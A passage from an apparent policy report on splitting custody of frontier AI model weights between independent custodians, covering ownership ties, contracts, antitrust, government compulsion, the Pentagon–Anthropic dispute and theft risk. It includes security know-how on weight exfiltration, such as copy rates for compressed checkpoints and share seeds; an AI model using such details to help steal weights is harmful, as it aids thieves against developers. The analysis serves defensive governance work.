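| Software | Separate builds and separate update systems | One corrupted update reaches both | Component lists; independent builds that match |
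| Identity provider | Different companies to check staff logins | An intruder at the provider impersonates staff at both | Configuration records, login tests |
| Insurers and auditors | Different firms for each custodian | One outside firm holds the security details of both, or presses both to use the same product | Engagement letters, records of who received reports |

In the earlier example of joint risk, a small shared cause accounted for most of the chance that both custodians would fail. The table's rows on software updates and login services therefore deserve as much attention as shareholdings.

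The chip test will be the hardest to meet in full. Most AI developers use Nvidia's graphics chips, and TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and several of its rivals. A regulator could require different processors in the machines that store the parts and accept some overlap further up the supply chain. But different processors in the storage machines won't help if the custodians join their parts inside an enclave.

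Testing also creates a new tie between the custodians, because an inspector who examines both learns how to get into both. The regulator would therefore need two inspection teams with separate records.

### Developers and the clouds that own part of them

Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4 percent when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neither company's shares carry votes. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all, but it can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12 percent. A company that Anthropic's founders organised has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the trust elects most of the board.

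Amazon would therefore pass a test based on voting rights but fail one based on ownership. Ownership seems the better test, because a shareholder without a vote still gains when the company earns more.

Such a stake gives a custodian a reason to prevent theft, but it can also give it a reason to go along with unilateral deployment. Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion at the offering price. If Anthropic's weights leaked through Amazon's fault, Amazon could lose far more than any bond a regulator is likely to demand. But if Anthropic's leaders wanted to use the model improperly in a way that would make the company more valuable, Amazon would lose money by refusing. Amazon could also secretly copy the weights for its own use without hurting its stake, unless someone discovered the copy.

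Anthropic both buys from Amazon and Google and sells through them. It has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and about $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses the services. The Amazon contract averages $11 billion a year, which is under 2 percent of Amazon's 2024 sales of $638 billion, so Amazon would pass a 5 percent revenue test. Anthropic would fail one that counted sales made through a partner, because about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google has further influence because it can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

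Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent. Only the foundation appoints the board, according to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026). Microsoft's figure dates from OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation and includes securities that could convert into shares, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026). Later share sales may have reduced Microsoft's stake.

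OpenAI also brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). EU audit law calls for extra scrutiny when one client provides over 15 percent of an audit firm's fees for three years in a row. Microsoft would pass a similar test, but it would surely hesitate to anger a customer that brings in $10 billion a quarter. For companies this large, a regulator might want a limit in dollars as well.

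### Four possible pairs

**A developer and its main cloud provider** would be the easiest pair to set up because they already have contracts, secure connections and enough hardware. Anthropic with Amazon, or OpenAI with Microsoft, would fail the ownership test. Either pair would also fail the cloud test if the developer kept its part on the provider's servers, since the provider would then host both parts.

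**Two cloud providers** do best on the technical tests. Amazon and Google have their own data centres, login systems and AI chips. But if the model were Anthropic's, both custodians would be part-owners of the developer and earn fees from selling its model, so both would profit from approving its requests. They also sell competing models and could learn from Anthropic's weights. Replacing one of them with Microsoft wouldn't solve the ownership problem, because Microsoft bought Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the public offering. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC took part in the same sale, so several chip makers that custodians might rely on are also shareholders.

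**Two rival developers** can share investors, which makes them less independent than they look. Microsoft, for example, owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google bought about $10 billion of the shares in the private sale. All other buyers, including Microsoft, bought the remaining $16 billion, about 1 percent of a company valued at $1.5 trillion, so Microsoft's purchase in that sale was too small to break a 5 percent limit on common owners. Rivals also have a use for each other's weights, and they might block proper requests in order to hold back a competitor.

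**A company and a non-profit** can avoid shared ownership, but a non-profit isn't necessarily independent. The OpenAI Foundation would be unsuitable as the second custodian of OpenAI's models because it owns a quarter of the company and appoints its board. An outside non-profit would need funding from outside the developer. It would also struggle to pay for the hardware to run half of a frontier model, and renting that hardware could bring in a cloud company with ties to the developer. Holding a 32-byte key share would be much cheaper.

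### The Prio systems

Separate organisations have jointly run a two-server system for years, though to protect statistics rather than AI models. Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh of Stanford University published in 2017, adds up private numbers from many devices. Each phone or browser splits its number into two shares and sends one to each server. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and the operators then combine the two totals to get the overall sum without revealing anyone's number.

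Apple and Google used Prio during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their phones could warn people who had been near an infected person, and health authorities wanted to know how well the warnings worked. Five organisations ran the US system, according to Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021):

- Apple and Google each ran a server that collected encrypted shares from its own users' phones, checked that the phones were genuine, and passed the shares on.
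- The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind the website-certificate service Let's Encrypt, added up one set of shares.
- The National Cancer Institute, a US government body, added up the other set.
- MITRE, a non-profit research corporation, combined the two totals and showed the results to health authorities.

By June 2021, the system covered eleven states and Washington, D.C., and ISRG had processed over two billion measurements.

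Apple and Google wrote that independent parties had to run the two adding servers and that the design assumed these parties would not collude. They also said their own servers kept no contributions after passing them on. According to MITRE (2023), the main data-use agreement was between the health authority and MITRE. MITRE's job was to handle the totals, so that agreement alone would not have stopped the two adding servers' operators from pooling individual shares.

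*Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022) describes how the operators separated the two adding servers technically by putting them on different clouds, Amazon's and Google's. A program on Amazon's cloud needed four exchanges of credentials to fetch a file from Google's, and an error in setting up any of the accounts involved could have undermined the privacy guarantee. A full test required at least three organisations to coordinate.

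Apple still had a role on both sides, because it certified the encryption keys of both adding servers and phones relied on those certificates. If Apple had certified two keys of its own instead, it could have read both shares from any phone whose traffic it received. A regulator who checked only ownership, boards and cloud providers would have missed this risk.

Google supplied one of the clouds, ran a collecting server and later helped pay for one of the adding organisations. ISRG thanked Google and Facebook for funding development of its Prio service, which it renamed Divvi Up. ISRG's *Divvi Up Receives Funding from Internet Society Foundation and Meta* reports later funding from the foundation and Facebook's parent company. None of this suggests that anyone cheated, but the 5 percent revenue test would require ISRG to disclose how much each funder gave.

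Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, first tested Prio on non-sensitive data, running both servers itself. It later hired ISRG to run one. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) justifies the choice on the grounds that cheating would put ISRG's good reputation at risk, and cites no contractual penalty. Mozilla's *Privacy-Preserving Attribution* (2024), on an experiment in measuring advertisements, stated publicly that no single organisation would ever have both pieces of a user's data. A third company, Fastly, relayed the pieces to hide the user's internet address from both servers.

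Mozilla paid for that service, according to *Intent to Experiment* (Thomson, 2024), and Mozilla's *Firefox service providers and partners* lists ISRG as a supplier. Mozilla also writes the browser that splits the data, so it could change the browser to send itself the unsplit data. A developer that splits its own weights has the same power, because it holds the complete model before the split.

*Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026) calls finding an independent organisation to run the second server the hardest barrier to using such systems. Divvi Up, run by the non-profit ISRG, has processed over 4.5 billion reports in more than three years, so a non-profit can do this job reliably. But a single Firefox user's page-load time is worth almost nothing to ISRG, while a frontier model could be worth billions to a custodian, so the risk to its reputation may not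 be enough to deter it from colluding.

An advertising system from Google comes closer to the method of encrypting the weights and splitting the key. Google and the consulting firm Accenture each held part of a decryption key, and both released their parts only to approved software inside an enclave. Accenture began operating its half in September 2023, on Amazon's cloud, and promised to follow policies under which Google has no special access to the keys. Google also hired the security firm NCC Group to check the design. NCC Group found no significant way for anyone to get a complete key, according to Google's *Validating the security of the Aggregation Service*. Still, Google chose and contracted both Accenture and NCC Group. For model weights, a regulator could choose and contract both firms instead, and collect their fees from the developer.

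### Contract terms

If the custodians are the only parties to their contract, they can agree to change it or ignore a breach. A regulator or independent trustee should therefore sign it too, with the right to inspect, sue and block amendments.

A contractual penalty large enough to deter collusion may be hard to enforce. In the earlier example, deterring collusion over a model worth $1 billion to each custodian required a fine of more than $2.1 billion. US courts generally enforce a contractual sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, not if it is meant to punish. The parties could base the sum on the cost of training a replacement and the expected lost sales. A fine set by law, or as a condition of a licence, would avoid this difficulty.

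The audit clause should allow surprise visits and tests of live permissions. It should also require proof, as far as proof is possible, that each custodian deleted its old share after every refresh. To prevent a repeat of the Ronin breach, emergency access should end automatically after a few hours, and staff at both organisations should confirm that it no longer works.

A merger can end the custodians' independence. The contract could require notice before either custodian agrees to a sale, and forbid completing the sale until a new custodian has taken over the departing one's share. The remaining custodian and the new one would then refresh their shares, in case the old custodian kept a copy. The same requirements should apply when an investor crosses an ownership limit or a custodian moves to the other's cloud provider.

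In an insolvency, creditors will look for anything they can sell. US bankruptcy law often overrides clauses that end a contract just because one side is insolvent, and it can temporarily stop the other side from taking property back. The custodian should hold its part in trust, so that the part never belongs to the custodian's creditors, and should promise not to pledge it as security for a loan. The contract also needs a named successor and a tested way to transfer the part. Developers borrow heavily too. Rijo describes $42 billion of Broadcom notes, at 9 percent interest, that pay Anthropic's chip rent.

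### When rivals share a veto

If two competing developers must both approve each use of a model, one of them has a say in what the other can sell. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It still applies if the developers set up a joint company to make the decisions. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), the Supreme Court held that 32 football teams were still separate businesses making an agreement when they licensed their trademarks through a jointly owned company.

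A safety purpose doesn't automatically make such an agreement legal either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

However, courts judge many joint projects case by case, and a narrow veto would be easier to defend than a broad one. The custodians could agree in advance on a list of dangerous uses, give the decisions to staff who don't work on sales or products, and record the reason for each refusal. A power to delay a rival's launch, influence its prices or see its customer data would risk a lawsuit. A custodian could even infer from the number of requests how well a rival's product is selling. Anthropic already warns in its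 filing that its cloud partners can see its pricing and commercial terms on their platforms.

Companies can ask the US Department of Justice in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The Defense Production Act also gives them a defence against antitrust claims when they act under certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved. EU law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts some whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers. A second custodian that sells no AI models would avoid most of these antitrust problems, because US courts usually treat agreements between a company and its supplier more leniently than agreements between competitors.

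## Governments that can command one custodian or both

Two custodians can have different owners, clouds and staff and still be subject to the same government. If both keep their parts of a model in Virginia, a federal agency can send orders to both at the same time, and no contract between them can excuse them from obeying a valid order.

A government that commands only one custodian can stop the model, because both parts are needed to run it. Split custody would therefore give the US government a second company it could send an order like its June 2026 directive to Anthropic. A government that commands one custodian could also obtain that custodian's part of the weights. This part would be useless if it were an additive share, but would help the government reconstruct the missing layers if it were half of the layers. The government would have to command both custodians, or command one and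 break into the other, to run the whole model against their will.

### What US law can compel

Congress has passed no law on shares of model weights, so the answers in this table are based on powers it created for letters, telephone records and factories.

| Power | Hand over a share? | Keep the model running? | Stay silent? | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant, with the CLOUD Act for data abroad | Yes, if a judge finds a link to a crime | Not by itself | Often, through a separate court order | Established for company data, untested for weights |
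| National security letter | No, only basic customer and billing records | No | Yes | Established |
| Secret search order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | Yes, if the target is a foreign power or its agent | No, only help with the search | Yes | Established for searches, untested for weights |
| Defense Production Act | Doubtful | Probably | Not by itself | Established for goods and ordinary services, untested for AI without usage limits |
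| Emergency economic powers | No, but they can freeze foreign-owned property | No, but they can stop dealings with foreigners | Not by themselves | Established for sanctions, untested for split custody |
| Wartime control of communications | Possibly | Possibly | Unclear | Untested for data centres |

A judge can issue a **search warrant** if there is probable cause to believe that a place holds evidence of a crime or something used to commit one. A warrant would therefore suit an investigation into misuse of the model, but not an agency that simply wants the model for itself.

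The closest precedent is a 2013 case in which the FBI was investigating one user of Lavabit, an encrypted email service, and a federal court ordered the owner to hand over the keys that protected all of his customers' traffic. He was under a gag order, and at first he supplied the keys as eleven pages of tiny print. The court fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy, and he then closed the service. An appeals court upheld the penalty but ruled that he had raised his main objections too late, so it never decided whether the government may demand such keys. A company acting as custodian also could not refuse on the grounds of self-incrimination, because US law gives that right to individuals but not to companies.

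The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. Whether a custodian counts as such a provider is untested. The US government may not need the Act, since US courts have long enforced ordinary subpoenas for records held abroad. In the 1980s, they fined the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with a branch in Florida, more than $1.8 million for its delay in producing records from the Caribbean.

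A warrant does not usually oblige anyone to do work for the government, such as running half a model. Prosecutors sometimes ask courts to order such help under the All Writs Act of 1789. In 2016, a California court used the act to order Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the FBI found another way into the phone before the dispute was resolved. Weeks before the FBI got in, a judge in New York had refused a similar request. It therefore remains uncertain whether a court could force a custodian's engineers to help.

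**National security orders** matter more for their secrecy than for what they can collect. The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge, but it can't use one to demand a share. A FISA search order can cover much more, and the statute lets the court direct a "landlord, custodian, or other specified person" to help in a way that keeps the search secret. However, the court must first find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A foreign spy inside one custodian might meet that test, but the custodian itself normally wouldn't.

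If both custodians received gag orders, neither could warn the other, the developer or the regulator. Public reporting would not help much, because US law lets companies publish the number of national security orders they receive in broad bands, such as 0 to 499, so a company in the lowest band could have received none or hundreds. A custody contract can require each custodian to challenge a gag order in court, but not to violate it.

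**The Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other work. Congress renews most of it for limited periods. The Act is the most plausible way to keep a divided model running, because the government could place priority orders with both custodians. Its regulations let a company reject an order for a service it doesn't perform, so a custodian could argue that it has never offered to run the model without the agreed checks. No court has decided that question for an AI model. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Act to make developers report who held the weights of their most powerful models and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

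**Emergency powers** are broad, but courts enforce limits on them. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Modern emergency sanctions let a president freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, which could cut off a foreign custodian but would not give the president the weights. The Communications Act lets the president take control of communications facilities in wartime, and a government lawyer might argue that these include data centres. If the government lawfully took a custodian's property, the Constitution would require it to pay compensation.

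### Britain and China

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 fits key shares unusually well. It lets officials order someone to disclose the key to encrypted data that the officials have lawfully obtained, with permission from a judge or, in some cases, a minister. The Act defines a key to include data that unlocks information "with or without other keys", so a custodian could not refuse on the grounds that its share is useless alone. Refusal can bring up to two years in prison, or five in a national security case, and the order can require secrecy. British courts have convicted people under this law for withholding passwords, but nobody has tested it on model weights.

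China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep secret what they learn about it. Its wording is broad enough to cover handing over a share of the weights and helping to run the model, and a Chinese custodian would have little hope of contesting a demand before an independent court. China's Data Security Law also forbids anyone to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A custodian with offices in both China and the United States could therefore receive an order in one country that it would be a crime to obey in the other.

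### The Clipper chip

The US government built its own split-custody system for telephone encryption keys. The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993, which encrypted calls strongly but let the government listen when it had a lawful wiretap. Each chip had a unique 80-bit key, which the government divided into two components. NIST (1994) told a Senate subcommittee that knowing one component revealed nothing about the key, the same guarantee that additive sharing gives.

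On 4 February 1994, Attorney General Janet Reno named NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division as the two holders, or escrow agents. Her announcement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), said that both could protect sensitive information and respond promptly to wiretap requests. Both agents, like the FBI, belonged to the executive branch.

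Kammer (1994), in *Statement of Raymond G. Kammer*, described to the Senate how the government would decrypt a call. He was NIST's deputy director.

1. The chip sent a short field along with each call. It contained the chip's serial number and the key for that call, which the chip had encrypted with its own unique key.

2. Investigators with a wiretap read the serial number and sent it to both escrow agents, together with a certificate of their legal authority.

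3. Each agent sent back its component in encrypted form.

4. A special device decrypted and combined the components to get the chip's key, then used it to recover the key for the call.

The weak point was the second step. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994) required the certificate to identify the source of the authorisation, for example by docket number, and the date the authorisation ended. Each agent "shall release" its component after receiving the certificate. The rules didn't require the agents to request the court order itself, and in a federal case the government's lawyer could confirm the certificate afterwards. Because both agents relied on the same certificate, one false certificate could have obtained both components.

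People whose calls the government intercepted had little recourse. The rules gave them no rights, and a breach was not a reason to exclude the recording from a trial. The attorney general had written the rules without an act of Congress, so a later attorney general could have rewritten them.

The public had objected before Reno named the agents. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) counted comments from 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, nearly all of them opposed. Ten of the organisations and 199 of the individuals feared for individual rights, and some argued that the government could not act as an independent escrow agent. Seven commenters said that nobody could trust the government to run the system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225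 of the comments, so the totals overstate how many people had considered the issue independently.

In the same notice, NIST replied that choosing the agents was separate from the technical standard. The attorney general would choose them and review the release procedures. The system would allow decryption only when the law already permitted a wiretap, and nobody outside the government had to use the chip. This answered the complaint that Clipper created new wiretapping powers, but not the complaint that the agents lacked independence, since users still had to trust one branch of government to police itself. By June 1994, a government working group was considering agents outside the Cabinet departments, according to NIST's answers to the Senate.

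The chip never became popular, and the government eventually gave up on the policy. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four explanations: public knowledge of cryptography had advanced, people were challenging encryption rules in court, the White House and Congress disagreed, and companies feared for their growth abroad. It does not list misuse of the keys by an escrow agent, but the agents had little opportunity to misuse them because so few chips were in use.

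Clipper was designed to give the government access, whereas split custody would be meant partly to prevent it, but their release rules can still be usefully compared. A regulator could choose two unrelated custodians and then undo the benefit by requiring both to act on a certificate from the same agency. Requiring each custodian to see the original order, and allowing each to challenge it, would provide two checks.

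### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, spent the winter of 2025–26 pressing Anthropic to give up limits on military use of its Claude models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

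On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel service without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

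Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused the supply chain law at issue there. The judge noted that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat.

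The Washington case had the opposite result. In April, the appeals court refused to block the label while the case continued (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). On 25 September, it ruled two to one for the department. The majority reasoned that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block uses the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

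On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. It argued that the decision leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

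The department used its power as a customer against Anthropic. It never tried to seize the weights, and neither ruling decides whether it could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. Customer power would also work on many possible custodians. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. To protect those sales, a custodian might approve a request without receiving a legal order.

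Anthropic's limits existed only in its contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not technically enforce them or directly see how the department used Claude. Split custody could have made such limits enforceable, since a custodian could refuse to take part in a use it objected to. But it would also have strengthened the department's argument, because the appeals court's reasoning fits a custodian with a working veto better than it fit Anthropic.

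The dispute is also evidence that a company can resist. Anthropic kept its two limits, and the department continued to negotiate with it after imposing the penalties. It is less clear that a second custodian would, under similar pressure, keep limits that another company had written.

### Custodians in different countries

If one government can command both custodians, the obvious remedy is to put the second one in another country. A US court can't send marshals to a data centre in Switzerland, for example. This only works if the government has no other way to compel the foreign custodian.

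A Swiss subsidiary of a US company would probably fail, because US courts can order the parent to produce what it controls. A Swiss company with a large American branch would be in the same position as the Bank of Nova Scotia. The safest choice would be a company with no US parent, no US subsidiary, no significant US revenue, and no staff in the United States who could access the share. Even that company could face pressure through its employees, who travel and may have family elsewhere.

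The location of the machines also matters, because a government can seize equipment on its own territory no matter who owns it. If the custodians join their parts inside enclaves in Texas, the foreign custodian can withhold its key share the next time the software starts, but it has no technical way to recall the model that is already running. With multi-party computation, the US government would find only one share in Texas, but the computation would be slower because the parties would have to exchange messages across an ocean.

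Friendly governments help each other obtain data. A CLOUD Act agreement between Britain and the United States lets each country's investigators send orders for data directly to providers in the other, mainly for serious crime. Their intelligence agencies also cooperate closely with those of Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the Five Eyes alliance. All five countries are among the nine founders in Forethought's proposed project, so the alliance would need only one other founder to reach the six required to decrypt the weights.

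Placing the second share in a rival state would reduce the risk that the two governments cooperate, but it would create other risks. A custodian in China would be unlikely to obey a US order, but the Chinese government would have that share, or could get it, and would need to steal only the other. Its intelligence services would have much more reason to attack the American custodian than if the second share were in Switzerland.

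The home government may also forbid the arrangement by restricting exports of the weights. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. The brief restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed that the government was still willing to control foreign access to particular models.

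No one has tested how such controls would treat a share. US rules already exclude some encrypted transfers from the definition of an export if no third party gets the means to decrypt the data. A lawyer could argue that an additive share deserves similar treatment because it carries no information about the weights. That argument would be much harder to make for readable layers. An export licence would also give the home government continuing influence, because the government could attach conditions or refuse permission for each new version of the model.

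A foreign custodian also gives a foreign government a veto over the model's use, which it might exercise during a trade dispute. The more hospitals, banks or armed forces depend on the model, the more harm that would do. The Pentagon objected even to an American supplier having a veto, so it would hardly accept a foreign supplier with one for a military system.

With a two-of-three arrangement across three countries, no single government could stop the model or rebuild it from its own custodian's share. But any two governments could run it without the third, so the choice of countries would matter even more. If two were close allies, the third would have almost no protection. Three countries that distrust each other would have more, but they might not agree to build the system.

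### The case for a lawful override

Many people would object to a private custodian that could stop an elected government from using a model to defend the country. Voters can remove a government but not the board of a cloud company or a foreign non-profit. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made this argument in the Anthropic dispute. In a post quoted by the radio station WFMD, he wrote, "Military authority and operational control belong to the Commander-in-Chief" and the department, "not a tech company".

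Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, gives a more qualified version for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He argues that the military can't plan around an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. But he agrees with the California judge that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review, and he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself written that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Thayer and Amodei disagree about whether a company that does supply the military may keep a few limits of its own.

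Thayer's conditions would need some changes to fit split custody. A company can decline the government's business only if the government can't then order it to participate. Court review helps only if it happens before the government has the weights, because nobody can verify afterwards that the government deleted every copy. An override could therefore leave each custodian with its own share and compel them to run the model for a stated purpose and period, after which they could stop.

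The harder problem is who may trigger the override. Davidson and colleagues list heads of state among the people most likely to use AI to seize power, so an override that the executive could use alone would allow one of the cases that split custody is meant to prevent. Requiring approval by a court or the legislature would be safer, but it might be too slow during a cyber attack. For surveillance, FISA compromises by letting the attorney general approve an emergency search immediately but requiring an application to the court within seven days. If a model could help someone take over a government, seven days might be long enough for them to do it before the court rules.

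## Theft: what divided custody blocks and what it leaves open

Split custody makes the weights harder to steal, but only after the model has been divided and every complete copy destroyed. It does not stop people who can get what they want from the model's answers, its developer's research, or a model that anyone can download.

### Where the weights are whole

A developer makes complete copies of a model at almost every stage of its life. During training, software regularly saves the whole model to disk as a checkpoint, so that a hardware fault doesn't ruin the run. Faults are common. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its largest model, or about one every three hours. A checkpoint from the last week of training would be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model.

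| Stage | Where complete copies exist | Why dividing the finished model doesn't cover them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | In the memory of the training chips | The chips need readable weights to adjust them |
| Checkpoints | On disk, from many points in the run | Staff keep some to study or to restart training |
| Evaluation | On the servers of the testing teams | Testing usually starts before training ends |
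| Fine-tuning | On the machines that make each variant | Every new variant starts out whole |
| Service | In every data centre that runs the model | Copies may stay behind after a move to split custody |
| Backups | On disks or tapes at other sites | Staff can forget that they exist |
| Division | On the machine that makes the shares | It holds the weights, both shares and any random seed |

Some of these copies are easier to steal than the original. Developers often compress a model to 4 bits per weight to make it cheaper to run, which shrinks a trillion weights from 2 TB to 0.5 TB. Under the earlier limit of one megabyte per second, a thief could copy the compressed version in six days instead of 23. If the dividing machine generated custodian A's share from a short seed, a thief could recreate the whole share by copying only the seed, which is a few dozen bytes long.

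Early copies add substantially to the risk of theft, by a rough calculation. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that thieves have a 5 percent chance per year of stealing a complete model and a 1.16 percent chance of stealing both parts of a divided one. If a developer trains a model for three months and then divides it, the risk over two years is about 3.3 percent, compared with 9.8 percent if the model stays whole. The three months of training account for more than a third of that 3.3 percent. If someone also forgets a complete backup, and thieves have a 2 percent chance per year of finding it, the two-year risk doubles to about 6.6 percent.

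The model's lead over its rivals is also greatest when it is new. A developer that releases several models a year will nearly always have another complete set of weights in training, and a thief would probably want that one most.

### Proving that nobody kept a copy

Copying a file doesn't change it, so an inspector who examines the original can't tell how many copies exist. Access logs might record the copying, but the developer controls the logs, and its leaders may want to keep a copy.

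An inspector can test whether a particular disk holds a copy of the weights by filling it with random data and then asking for a calculation whose answer depends on all of that data. A correct and prompt answer is good evidence that the disk has no room left for the weights, but there could still be a copy on another disk in another building.

Destroying a key is easier than erasing hundreds of disks. If the developer has encrypted every checkpoint and backup from the start, it can make all of them unreadable by destroying the keys. The inspector then has to be satisfied that nobody copied a key, or the weights while they were decrypted for use on the chips.

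The most convincing evidence would come from an independent body that listed every storage device in the training cluster before the run, recorded what left the cluster, and wiped or removed the devices afterwards. The developer would have to accept this intrusion before it knew whether the model would be worth protecting.

### Training the model in two halves

Training with layer splitting would avoid the problem, because each custodian would save checkpoints of just its own half. However, Long and colleagues have only simulated this with small models.

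Training a frontier model would need a very fast connection between the custodians. If one half of the model passes 16,384 numbers to the other for each token, at 16 bits per number, then each token requires 32 KB to be sent forward and a correction of the same size to be sent back. Training on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days would therefore need about 63 GB per second in each direction. Dedicated fibre-optic lines can carry that much, but at that rate half of a trillion-weight model could pass through in 16 seconds, so a limit on outgoing data would give almost no protection against theft over that connection.

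Evaluation and fine-tuning would also have to run across both custodians, since one complete copy made for a test would undo the benefit. Each custodian would still have readable layers and could try model completion. Alternatively, the developer could train inside enclaves and split the key to the checkpoints from the beginning. Complete, readable weights would then exist on the chips but not on the disks.

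Under either approach, the developer's staff still know how to train a model. With enough chips, the developer can train a second one that no custodian holds any part of.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights grades security from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker the defences could probably stop. The last column of this table applies those grades to split custody, assuming no complete copies remain.

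| Level | Attacker | Scale of the attack | What a second custodian adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Little, since basic security should be enough |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Some protection against a careless mistake at one firm |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | A lot against an insider, less against a group that can attack both firms |
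| SL4 | Standard operation by a leading state service | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | A second set of defences, if the two have few suppliers in common |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by such a service | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Delay, and more chances to notice the attack |

Two custodians at SL3 don't together provide SL4 or SL5 security, because a method that works against one may well work against the other, and a state intelligence service has the resources to attack both. If the weights are split into additive shares, a weak second custodian doesn't reduce security, since the thief still has to defeat the stronger one. A weak custodian can reduce security if the weights are split by layer, because its half is readable.

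The developer could spend the money for a second site on securing the first one instead. If that brought the first site's yearly risk of theft below the divided model's 1.16 percent, keeping the model in one place would protect it better. RAND recommends storing the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them, which tends to favor a single site.

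### One insider

Two-person approval inside a firm is weak against an administrator who can change the approval software or a manager who can tell a subordinate to approve. Neither has authority at a second custodian, which is the main protection split custody adds against insiders.

Split custody should not replace the in-house rule that two people must approve access to the weights. If 20 people at one firm can request access and any two of them can approve it, 190 pairs could conspire. If two custodians with 20 such people each drop the rule, a theft needs only one person from each, and there are 400 possible pairs. People at different custodians are less likely to know each other, but a foreign intelligence service could introduce them. If both custodians keep the rule, a theft takes four people.

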